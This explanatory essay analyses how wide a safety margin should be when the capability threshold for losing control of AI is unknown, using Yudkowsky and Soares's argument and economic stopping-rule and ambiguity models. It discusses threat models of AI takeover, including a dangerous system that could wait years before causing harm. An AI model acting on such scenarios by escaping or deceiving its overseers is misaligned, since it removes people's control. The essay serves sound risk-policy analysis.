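# Safety margins when the location of a catastrophic AI threshold is unknown

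## The argument from an unknown danger threshold

A safety margin is the distance between a chosen limit and the point where danger may begin. An engineer who knows that a cable snaps at ten tonnes can rate it for two. The choice is much harder when nobody knows the breaking point and finding it by experiment would cause the accident that the margin is meant to prevent.

Some researchers and campaigners hold that artificial intelligence (AI) poses a problem of this kind. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train increasingly capable models, and several developers openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Along the way, AI may cross a threshold of capability beyond which people permanently lose control of it. Nobody knows where that threshold is, so on this view development should stop well before superintelligence.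 How early to stop is a question in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Economists, climate scientists and ecologists have worked on versions of this question for decades, and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

### The premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the argument most plainly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and in 2025 they published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of its online supplement, *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they answer the question in the title with a flat no, because "We don't know where the critical thresholds are." In steps, the argument is this:

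1. There is a level of AI capability beyond which a catastrophe follows.
2. Nobody knows where that level is.
3. Nobody can undo the crossing.
4. The crossing may come without a clear warning.
5. Therefore developers should stop well short of any level where the threshold might lie.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first two premises mainly by comparing human and chimpanzee brains. The chimpanzee's is very similar but about a quarter of the size, and the human brain has no extra module for being very clever. Someone examining both from the outside would have struggled to tell which species would one day walk on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI engineers are no better placed, since they cannot predict a new system's specific capabilities before running it. They liken humanity to a person sprinting towards a cliff in darkness and fog. One possible threshold is the point at which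 AI can automate all AI research, which a company might reach quietly in its own laboratory.

The comparison establishes that a gradual change in one quantity, here brain size, can lead to an enormous change in what a species can do. But it is a single case, and people had brains of modern size for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. That delay suggests that brain size alone did not cause the change, and also that people may cross a threshold long before its effects appear.

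Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the danger avoided is greater than the loss of the medicines, knowledge and wealth that people would have had without stopping. The second premise, taken literally, also doesn't settle where to stop, because a threshold that might lie anywhere might lie just above today's best model or just below it. "Well short" specifies a limit only after someone has ruled out some possible locations, or at least judged some more likely than others. Decision theorists call such a judgement, made before further evidence comes in, a prior.

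### Four uncertainties

The general case for existential risk from AI doesn't require a threshold at an unknown location. John Hawthorne and his co-authors reduce it to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A person can accept both and still have no idea when to stop developing AI. The threshold argument adds claims about where the danger begins and whether there would be warning, and in doing so conflates four uncertainties: whether a threshold exists, where it lies, whether anyone would notice a crossing in time, and how bad it would be.

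Some formal work assumes the first premise, that a threshold exists. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) models an AI system in a stable, harmless state as being like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. A parameter, α, changes the shape of the bowl. When α exceeds a critical value, the resting place disappears or becomes unstable, and the system jumps to a distant state. The model makes the premise precise but does not support it, because the critical value is assumed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes closer to deriving a threshold. It gives conditions under which virtually any objective defined by outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, and further conditions under which limiting the agent's capability averts the catastrophe and leaves the agent useful. But developers often freeze a system's parameters before deploying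 it, and a frozen system is not explicitly optimising such an objective. The paper leaves open when frozen systems are safe.

Jakub Kraus (2025) challenges the premise most directly in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system strong enough to be a point of no return. Kraus thinks this break is far from certain. Without it, developers could keep using each generation of AI to make the next one safer.

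Danger might also rise gradually, with no threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats irreversible loss of control as a hazard that grows with capability. A fixed threshold at an unknown location also gives a hazard rate, which is the chance that the next increase in capability crosses the threshold, given that no earlier increase did. The two accounts differ on what happens if development halts. With a fixed threshold, halting before reaching it is safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a model of a given capability adds some danger every month it exists, apart from the danger of training a stronger one, so a halt would reduce the risk without ending it.

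Yudkowsky and Soares give a very wide range for the threshold's location. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also in the supplement, suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross it, or that crossing it might take an entirely different architecture and a decade. If a larger model is enough, the margin is already gone, but if a new architecture is needed, a halt today would give up years of useful and harmless progress.

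The supplement is more careful than the slogan about whether anyone would notice the danger in time. In *Will there be warning shots?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer "maybe". They worry that getting a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not produce a tenth of the damage, and that any disaster visible enough to alarm people would probably come from a much weaker system and teach them the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to build a bioweapon, for example, developers might conclude that the world needed better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that engineers could learn from a near miss. NASA traced the probable cause of the Apollo 1 fire to a particular kind of wire, but nobody can trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause in that way. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and others also warn that accidents might not come in time to win support for a ban.

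OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, as it recounts in *People must remain in control of the future*. Yudkowsky and Soares's August 2025 claim that humanity had met the existing signs with "a collective shrug" is therefore no longer quite fair. Developers do sometimes stop, but it is still unknown whether they would recognise the threshold when they crossed it.

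In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) distinguish catastrophes that humanity can probably survive, such as cyberattacks or wars, from permanent disempowerment, which it cannot reverse. Only permanent disempowerment is severe enough to fit the third premise. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Such estimates combine all four uncertainties into one number, so they help in deciding whether to worry but hardly at all in deciding where to stop.

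### Units for a margin

A limit on training computation is the easiest to state in advance, because a regulator can count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetical steps, planned for a training run before it starts. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of this type, at 10^24 FLOP. A tenfold margin can be narrower than it sounds. Developers usually enlarge the training data along with the model, so a model four times larger takes roughly sixteen times the computation, and a tenfold margin would not cover even the smaller of the two gaps that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. The margin also shrinks over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. If they cut the computation needed for a given result to a third every year, a tenfold margin would last about two years.

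Capability is closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. Developers already use capability thresholds, which are tested levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them as levels at which access to a model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm. Developers set these thresholds themselves, and the catastrophic threshold may lie above or below them. OpenAI would base shared standards partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

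Mike Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. If he is right, "well short" of a threshold has no meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar objection in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?* that a person who is better at two thousand things than someone else is plainly ahead, whatever the units. Their reply is enough to say that one system is more capable than another, but a safety margin also requires saying by how much.

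Another approach is to set the margin as a probability and refuse any step whose chance of crossing the threshold exceeds some ceiling. A ceiling of one in a million is a wider margin than one in a hundred. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a related approach to the misuse of AI by criminals or terrorists, deriving limits from expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. Probability measures the risk of crossing directly, while the other units are only proxies for it, but someone has to supply the probabilities.

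A safety margin can also be measured in time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has announced that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) to improve later models, and he recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated that the 14-day wait would delay the point of no return by 84 days if six generations of models remained before it. A delay improves safety only if people use it to find out where the threshold is or to make crossing it survivable.

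### Risk, ambiguity and the rules for choosing

Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity (also called Knightian uncertainty), where no single set of probabilities can be defended. A baker, for example, makes loaves for £1 each, sells them for £2 and throws away any left over. On any Saturday either 20 or 100 customers come, each wanting one loaf. The baker faces risk if years of records show that 100 customers come on 60% of Saturdays, and ambiguity if the shop has just opened in an unfamiliar town.

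The expected-value rule is to choose the option with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability. With those records, the baker makes 100 loaves because the average profit is £36, compared with a certain £20 from making 20.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely each outcome is. Under this rule, the baker makes 20 loaves, because each extra loaf would cut the profit on a quiet day by £1.

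Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. The baker therefore makes 60 loaves, which falls £40 short of that best choice whichever crowd turns up. Any other number would make one of the two shortfalls larger.

An ambiguity-averse person prefers known odds to unknown ones, even when choosing them means giving something up. For example, an ambiguity-averse commuter might take a slow train with a published punctuality record over a new and possibly faster one without a record.

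Ruin avoidance is the rule of refusing gambles that could bring an unrecoverable loss, even at good odds. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger's whole family.

The precautionary principle is a family of principles according to which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. A cook follows one of these principles by throwing out a wild mushroom that nobody can identify, even without proof that it is poisonous.

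Under three of the rules, the same baker with the same facts would bake 100, 20 and 60 loaves, so the width of a margin can depend as much on the rule as on the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares do not name a rule in their case against waiting, though their insistence on acting before anyone is certain is precautionary in form. Häggström's taxi passenger has a figure of 1% to work with, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Experts do offer percentages, but these are opinions that are not based on a record of past trials. Anyone who accepts them as probabilities can calculate an expected value, while anyone who rejects them must either use a rule that does not need probabilities or argue for a prior.

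### Prohibiting superintelligence or halting now

The best-known demand in this debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, sets no numerical threshold. The nonprofit published it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The two conditions put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. One signatory, Zvi Mowshowitz, does not read them as requiring zero risk. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he asks for a risk that is very low and far below today's.

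Prohibiting superintelligence is different from halting frontier training. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, presents controllable AI tools as an alternative to "slowing down AI development", and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense". A company could obey the prohibition and still train a stronger model every few months, as long as none was superintelligent. The institute's documents also define that threshold inconsistently. The statement's preamble refers to outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release refers to "most" of them, a lower threshold that would require companies to stop earlier.

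Which demand makes sense depends partly on how far below superintelligence the threshold lies. If it lies at superintelligence or only a little below, a prohibition on superintelligence leaves room for much useful work below the threshold. If it lies at the point where AI can automate AI research, a company could cross it without breaking the prohibition, and the first superintelligence might follow before anyone could enforce the rule. Scher and colleagues take this second possibility seriously and want to stop before AI can automate AI research. Enforcement also matters, because an inspector can count a training run's computation beforehand but cannot certify what the run will produce. Some proposals combine the two demands. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders are pushing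 a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI until federal safeguards are in place.

People who accept the argument disagree about what should be done. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt frontier development now. Häggström wants companies to stop even if their rivals do not, and compares Amodei's slowdown to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Andrea Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

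Others would continue AI development under limits. OpenAI proposes evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of adequate safeguards at each capability threshold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and favours a slower pace because, he argues, the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build AI. Kraus doubts that there is a sharp threshold but grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

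## Models of a resource with an unknown limit

In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked how fast someone should eat a cake of unknown size, which will run out without warning. An oil field or a fishery poses a similar problem. People gain by using more, but the supply collapses once their total use passes a limit that nobody has located. The argument for stopping AI development early has the same structure, with AI capability corresponding to the amount of cake already eaten.

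An unknown limit justifies a safety margin only if crossing it causes a further loss. In Kemp's cake-eating model, the eating ends when the cake runs out, but nothing worse happens. The eater therefore has no reason to leave any cake and decides only how fast to eat. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, note that later work on the cake-eating problem kept the assumption of no further loss, and they add one that occurs when the limit is crossed.

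Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied limits of the more dangerous kind in the 1990s, in papers on endangered species, groundwater and global warming. A town that pumps too much from a coastal aquifer, for example, may draw in seawater and spoil the supply. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) credit Tsur and Zemel with the stopping rule for a catastrophe that strikes as soon as the total passes the threshold. Liski and Salanié prove the rule under weaker assumptions and then allow a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. Lemoine and Traeger have used the version without delay in climate models.

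### The stopping rule

Suppose a planner has reached level x and nothing has gone wrong. The planner can stay there or take one more small step.

1. The step brings a gain, g.
2. The step may cross the threshold. Before setting out, the planner gave a probability F(x) to a threshold at or below x, and a density f(x) to a threshold exactly there. Reaching x safely rules out everything below it and leaves a probability of 1 − F(x) for everything above. The chance that the next step crosses, for each unit of distance, is therefore h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)). This is the hazard rate.
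3. Crossing costs D(x), the difference between staying safely at x for good and suffering the catastrophe.
4. The expected cost of the step is the hazard rate times the damage, h(x) × D(x).

The planner should go on while the gain is larger than the expected cost, and stop where the two are equal:

g = h(x) × D(x)

Under the rule, the planner compares the next step with staying put and ignores the total risk run since the start. That is enough as long as the expected damage from another step is never lower at higher levels, because then if the next step isn't worth taking, no later step is either. Liski and Salanié ensure this by assuming that neither the hazard rate nor the damage falls as the level rises. The assumption about the hazard rate is a significant restriction.

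### A scale from 0 to 100

In one model, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. Each step along the scale is worth 1. Crossing the threshold causes a loss of D, measured in the same units, but the planner keeps the gains from earlier steps.

At the start, the next step has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold. Once the planner has safely reached 60, only 40 possible locations for the threshold remain, so the chance is 1 in 40. At position x the chance is 1/(100 − x), so the rule becomes 1 = D/(100 − x) and the best stopping point is 100 − D. If D is 40 the planner stops at 60, and if D is 90 the planner stops at 10. If D is 100 or more, even the first step is not worth taking.

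Averaging over the whole journey gives the same answer. A planner who intends to stop at x has an x in 100 chance of crossing the threshold on the way, on average at x/2. The plan is worth (x/100) × (x/2 − D) + (1 − x/100) × x, which is highest at x = 100 − D.

These stops are less cautious than they look. With D at 40, the planner who aims for 60 accepts a 60% chance of catastrophe for an average profit of 18 steps. With D at 90, the planner accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe for an average profit of half a step, so a planner who never set out would lose only that half step. The example also gives no reason to err on the side of caution once D is settled, since stopping 20 steps too early reduces the average profit by 2 steps, the same as stopping 20 steps too late.

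If crossing also destroys the earlier gains, the damage at x is D + x, because the planner loses everything gained so far. The planner then stops where (D + x)/(100 − x) equals 1, which is at x = (100 − D)/2. This gives 30 for D = 40 and 5 for D = 90. Even with D = 0, the planner would stop at 50. This version fits AI gains that extinction would cut off, such as the further use of a new medicine, but not gains that people have already enjoyed, such as a past holiday.

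### The shape of the prior

Under the stopping rule, a planner who knows less about a threshold does not necessarily stay further away from it. Suppose the planner learns that the threshold lies between 40 and 60, with every location in that range equally likely. The first 40 steps are then free of risk. The next step has a 1 in 20 chance of crossing the threshold, which is too dangerous for any D above 20, so the planner stops at 40 whether D is 30 or 90.

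If the threshold may lie anywhere from 0 to 100, its average location is still 50, but the planner stops at 70 when D = 30 and at 10 when D = 90. With the smaller damage, the planner who knows less goes further, even past 60, where the better-informed planner would be certain of catastrophe. Wider uncertainty puts some of the danger close to the start, which favours stopping early, but it also spreads the danger over a longer range, which makes each step safer. In this example the two effects balance at D = 60, so more uncertainty widens the margin when the damage is larger than that and narrows it when the damage is smaller.

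Both of these priors have a hazard rate that rises as the planner runs out of places where the threshold could be. Suppose instead that the hazard rate is constant, with a 1 in 50 chance of crossing at each step, so that the threshold is again 50 steps away on average. Safe progress then gives the planner no information about what lies ahead. If D is 30, each step brings an expected loss of 0.6 and a gain of 1, so the planner continues until the catastrophe happens. If D is 90, the expected loss is 1.8 and the planner never starts. The planner stops partway only if crossing also destroys earlier gains, because the potential loss then grows with each step until it outweighs the gain from continuing at 50 − D.

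A falling hazard rate suits someone who thinks the threshold is probably close, but who would conclude from a few safe steps that it is far away. Suppose the chance of crossing is 2/(50 + x) per step, which starts at 4%, falls to 2% by 50 and reaches 1% by 150. The average distance to the threshold is again 50. With D at 30, the first step has an expected loss of 1.2 and a gain of 1, so a planner who looked only one step ahead would not start. That would be a mistake, because every step beyond the tenth has an expected gain larger than its expected loss, and continuing indefinitely has an expected net value of 20. With D at 90, the planner should not start, but a planner with the same beliefs and values who had already got safely past 40 should never stop.

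The table gives the best stop under each prior for a planner starting from 0. The average threshold is 50 in every row.

| Prior for the threshold | D = 30, earlier gains kept | D = 90, earlier gains kept | D = 30, earlier gains lost | D = 90, earlier gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 70 | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Constant hazard rate | never stop | never start | 20 | never start |
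| Falling hazard rate | never stop | never start | never start | never start |

An average location for the threshold, such as a survey of experts might supply, is not enough to set a safety margin. With D at 30, a planner with a falling hazard rate should either never stop or never start, depending on whether the catastrophe wipes out earlier gains.

People who argue that the next model will probably be safe because AI has been safe so far are in effect assuming a falling hazard rate, while those who think each new model brings the threshold closer are assuming a rising one. Yudkowsky and Soares give a very wide range for the threshold, which is compatible with both assumptions.

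Whether the hazard rate rises or falls also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose someone thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range of training computation, up to some maximum. The hazard rate per tenfold increase rises throughout, while the hazard rate per FLOP falls until a training run reaches about 37% of that maximum, then rises. The best stopping point is the same in both units, provided the planner also converts the gains. A hazard rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit and the gain per unit.

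### Levels already tried

When crossing the threshold causes the catastrophe immediately, every level the planner has already reached safely remains safe. If the threshold lay below that level, the catastrophe would already have happened. The planner can stay there, or drop back and return, without any new risk, and takes a risk only by going above the highest level reached so far.

With D at 90, a planner starting from 0 should stop at 10, but a planner who takes over at 50, after a reckless predecessor got there without harm, should stay at 50. The next step has a 1 in 50 chance of crossing the threshold and an expected loss of 1.8, which is too high to justify going on. Going back to 10 would give up the benefits of the higher level without making anyone safer.

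Tsur and Zemel found that the optimal resting levels therefore form a range. In Liski and Salanié's version, a planner who starts below the range moves up to its lower end, one who starts inside it stays put, and one who starts above it moves down to its upper end. The upper end is the level at which ordinary costs, such as routine pollution damage, would outweigh the gains even if no catastrophe were possible.

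For AI, this would favour freezing development at the present level over withdrawing models already in use, even for someone who thinks developers should have stopped years ago. But it assumes that the present level has been shown to be safe, which is false if a catastrophe can take time to appear.

### Delayed catastrophes

Liski and Salanié model a planner who can trigger a catastrophe some time before it occurs, without knowing that it has been triggered. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, which cracks some time before it breaks. A skater who turns back after the crack will fall in closer to the shore, but the planner cannot detect the crack. Similarly, the Greenland ice sheet may have passed the point of irreversible melting in the 1970s, or may not reach it for years, and nobody can yet tell which. Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability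 that an earlier step has already triggered the catastrophe, given that nothing has happened so far.

The legacy depends on how fast the planner moved. On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose that the catastrophe follows the crossing after a random delay that averages ten years, with the same chance of ending in any year. A planner who jumps straight to 50 faces a 50% chance that the catastrophe is already on its way. If nothing happens, that chance falls to 27% after ten years and to about 5% after thirty. A planner who takes fifty years to cover the same distance, one step a year, arrives with a legacy of only 17%. The slower route was no safer, but the legacy is smaller because the planner has had time to see how most of the steps turned out.

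Delay also makes a catastrophe count for less to anyone who discounts the future, meaning that they give less weight to later gains and losses. Let α be the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives, which is 0.1 for a ten-year average delay, and let δ be the discount rate. Liski and Salanié multiply the damage by α/(α + δ). With δ at 3% a year, the factor is 0.1/0.13, or about 0.77, so a loss of 90 counts as 69 and the stopping point moves from 10 to about 31.

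That figure applies to a planner who is sure that no earlier step has crossed. A planner who is unsure has to weigh two costs, and at the stopping point Liski and Salanié's full rule is:

g = α/(α + δ) × [(1 − π) × h(x) × D(x) + π × D′(x)]

Here π is the legacy, and D′(x) is how much one more step would worsen a catastrophe. The next step may start a catastrophe if none is under way, but it can only worsen one that has already begun.

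When the damage is the same at every level (D′(x) = 0), a larger legacy makes the planner bolder. With D at 90 and a 20% chance that the catastrophe is already coming, the stopping point rises again, from 31 to about 45. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, since a planner who cannot reduce the damage may as well enjoy the time that is left. In one of their examples, a planner whose legacy exceeds a critical value goes on without limit and makes the catastrophe certain.

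If the damage grows steeply with the level, a high legacy makes the planner lower the level. Liski and Salanié simulate an epidemic in which the health system may collapse at some unknown number of infections. A planner who cares mainly about saving lives, and who takes over at 230 infections on the model's scale, orders a complete lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming and lets infections climb back to 230. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer but doesn't change the level to which infections return.

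Fatalism seems a poor guide to AI because it assumes that nobody can stop a catastrophe once something has triggered it. Liski and Salanié's planner can only reduce the damage. If people could still shut down a dangerous system after building it, a high chance that they had already built one would be a strong reason to turn back. The return to the old level is also questionable. It requires each year without a catastrophe to be evidence that none has been triggered. This is true in the model because a triggered catastrophe has the same chance of arriving every year. But if a dangerous system could wait ten years before causing harm, nine years without harm would be very little evidence of safety. In a related model of delay by Guillouët and Martimort, crossing the threshold makes a catastrophe more likely to arrive.

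Many other economic models have no hidden threshold and instead assume that a catastrophe becomes more likely the more heavily people use the resource. Liski and Salanié show that such models amount to assuming that the catastrophe has already been triggered, so the planner can only postpone it or limit the damage. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a model of this kind, with a hazard that continues even after a halt.

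### Discounting and extinction

The discount rate matters more than the delay factor suggests, because it can also determine the size of the loss. In a consumption example from an earlier version of *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2020), the catastrophe ends a steady stream of benefits worth u₀ a year, so the loss is u₀ divided by the discount rate δ. Suppose the stream is worth 2.7 steps a year and the delay is ten years. At a discount rate of 2%, the loss is 135 steps and the planner should not take a single step. At 3%, the loss is 90 and the planner should stop at 31. At 5%, the loss is 54 and the planner should stop at 64.

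Liski and Salanié take the discount rate as given, which is reasonable for a fishery, but extinction is different. The usual case for discounting is that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will mean less to them, but extinction would take their lives, not a pound. Money invested today can also compensate people for a future loss, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The remaining reason to discount is impatience. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a death today purely because it comes later, which is hard to justify to the person who dies.

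A very low discount rate can be justified because something else, such as an asteroid or a war, might end humanity first, in which case the earlier crossing would have caused no loss. If the chance of that were one in a thousand each year, the stopping point for a fixed loss of 90 would move from 10 to 11.

A delay also has value because people are alive in the meantime, and how much value depends on whose lives the planner counts. For a planner who counts only people alive today, and assumes they have forty years left on average, ten more years are about a quarter of what they stood to lose. That planner would stop at about 32, almost the same as with 3% discounting. A planner who also counts the generations who might live over the next hundred thousand years would give the ten years almost no weight and stop close to 10. Stopping near 32 is therefore defensible for extinction only if future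 generations count for little or nothing.

As the discount rate δ approaches zero, the loss u₀/δ grows without limit, so no one-time gain could justify even the smallest risk. But many gains from technology also last. If a step improves life permanently, its value is also divided by δ, and if the improvement comes without delay, the discount rate cancels out. A step with a 1% chance of ending everything is then worth taking only if it makes life permanently more than 1% better. This is still an expected-value test, under which a large enough improvement can justify a small chance of losing everything.

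### A stock that also fluctuates

In the models so far, the planner controls the level exactly, but real stocks also change on their own, as when a bad winter kills fish. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, study a reserve that rises and falls at random while the planner extracts from it. In their model, the system tips if the reserve falls to an unknown level, and the planner must then carry on with a poorer resource.

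The planner must track two numbers, the current reserve and the lowest it has ever been. While the reserve is above its record low, there is no immediate danger and the planner learns nothing about the threshold. But unlike Tsur and Zemel's planner, this one can't safely hold the reserve at the record low, because chance alone may push it lower.

In one case, Décamps and colleagues find that a planner at a record low should let the reserve recover to a set level and extract only what rises above it. This keeps a safety buffer above the record low, which has already proved safe. The required reserve shrinks as the system survives new lows, and the buffer is smaller than it would be if the system were certain to tip at the present record low. In another case, the reserve is so large that the planner should extract part of it at once and then follow the same rule.

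The remaining case has no best policy. The planner wants to cut the reserve to a lower level all at once, but only if this would not cross the threshold, because a larger reserve would be better after tipping. Extracting gradually lets the planner react as soon as the system tips, while extracting faster wastes less time. A slightly faster speed is always better, so the planner can only approach the ideal by searching for the threshold as fast as possible. This result assumes that a resource remains to be managed after tipping, so it does not support racing towards a threshold that nobody would survive.

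The buffer is more relevant to AI. Developers cannot predict exactly what a training run will produce, so a planner who wanted to stay at a given level of capability would have to aim below it, even if that level were known to be safe. The reserve in Décamps and colleagues' model drifts continuously, whereas a single training run could overshoot by a large amount before anyone could react.

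## Minimax regret and ambiguity aversion

A planner who thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale from 0 to 100 should stop at 100 − D, where D is the loss from crossing it. People who argue that nobody knows where AI becomes dangerous may object that we don't know enough to justify even this prior. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing with no prior, or with many priors at once. Some of these rules give a wider margin than maximizing expected value does, while others give the same margin or a narrower one.

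### Savage's axioms and Ellsberg's urn

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the main argument for always using a single prior. He listed axioms for rational choice between uncertain options and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if they had assigned every event a probability and chosen the option with the best average outcome. He derived these probabilities from the person's choices rather than assuming them. So if someone obeys the axioms, the bets they would accept about the AI threshold in principle reveal their prior for it, however little they know.

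One of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, states that if two options give the same result in some circumstances, a person choosing between them should ignore those circumstances. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that violate it. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls would win. Within each pair of bets, a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet they choose, so only red and black should matter. No single prior fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

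Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, point out that people often stick to these choices after someone has explained the inconsistency, which suggests that they aren't simply confused, though it doesn't show that they are right. Heal and Millner's objection to the sure-thing principle concerns problems such as climate change, where many plausible models disagree and nobody can test them properly in advance. They don't think it irrational to follow the principle when betting on an urn. According to Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Savage himself wanted to confine his theory to "small worlds", in which a person can imagine every contingency before acting.

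### Maximin

Another statistician, Abraham Wald, advocated maximin, which requires no probabilities. In the 0-to-100 example, the worst case for a planner who sets out is that the threshold lies just past 0, so the planner loses D and gains almost nothing. A planner who stays at 0 loses nothing, so under maximin the planner never moves if D is above zero, however small. Even if D were only a hundredth of a step, the planner would give up as many as 100 steps to avoid losing it.

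Maximin still requires a list of possible locations. If the planner knows that the threshold lies between 40 and 60, the first 40 steps are safe and the planner stops at 40. The nearest location on the list determines the margin, so the margin can depend on whether the planner counts a very unlikely location as possible. A planner who accepts that the AI threshold might lie just above today's best model would have to freeze development now, regardless of how much people lost by stopping or how little harm crossing would do.

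Heal and Millner object that maximin discards any useful information the planner has. A defender can reply that a planner who knows nothing has nothing to discard, but few people know so little about AI that they would treat a threshold one step ahead exactly like one far away. Maximin is also less decisive when halting could itself lead to disaster, for example by leaving the world without the AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. The choice then depends on which disaster the planner imagines as worse.

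### Minimax regret

Savage himself recommended minimax regret for situations with little information. The regret is a shortfall in hindsight, not a feeling, so the rule can apply to a catastrophe that nobody survives. In the example it works as follows:

1. If the threshold is at T, the best plan in hindsight is to stop just short of it, which is worth T.
2. A planner who stops safely at Q falls short by T − Q. This is largest when the threshold is at the top of the scale, where the shortfall is 100 − Q.
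3. A planner who crosses the threshold keeps the T earlier steps but loses D, so the shortfall is D wherever the threshold was.
4. For any plan that involves moving, the worst regret is therefore the larger of 100 − Q and D. Staying at 0 has a worst regret of 100.

If D is 60, a planner who stops at 40 has a worst-case regret of 60. Stopping earlier would increase it, and stopping later would leave it at 60. The earliest stop that minimises worst-case regret is therefore 100 − D, which is also the stop that maximises expected value. If D is above 100, the planner should not move, because every other plan risks a regret of more than 100.

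The rule does not favor the earliest of these stops. When D is 60, going all the way to 100 has the same worst regret of 60, even though it makes the catastrophe certain. The tie disappears if crossing also destroys the earlier gains, because the planner then loses more by crossing the further they have gone. The worst regret from crossing becomes Q + D, which equals 100 − Q when Q is (100 − D)/2. This stop, 20 when D is 60, is again the one that maximizes expected value.

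The two rules agree here because the prior is even. An expected-value planner stops when the distance left to the top equals D, and that distance is also the largest possible regret from halting. With a constant hazard rate, the scale has no top, so the regret from halting anywhere is unlimited, while the regret from never halting is only D. A minimax-regret planner therefore keeps going however large D is, but an expected-value planner would not start if the hazard were 1 in 50 and D were 90.

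Under minimax regret, even a remote possibility can move the stopping point a long way. Suppose a planner is 99.9% sure that the threshold lies between 0 and 100, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it lies between 100 and 1,000. With D at 90 and an even spread within each range, the expected-value stopping point is still about 10. A planner using minimax regret ignores the percentages and goes to at least 910. This matters for AI because Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the threshold may be a long way off. Under minimax regret, that possibility is a reason to go further, unless the loss from crossing exceeds everything people could gain by going on, in which case the planner should not take even one step.

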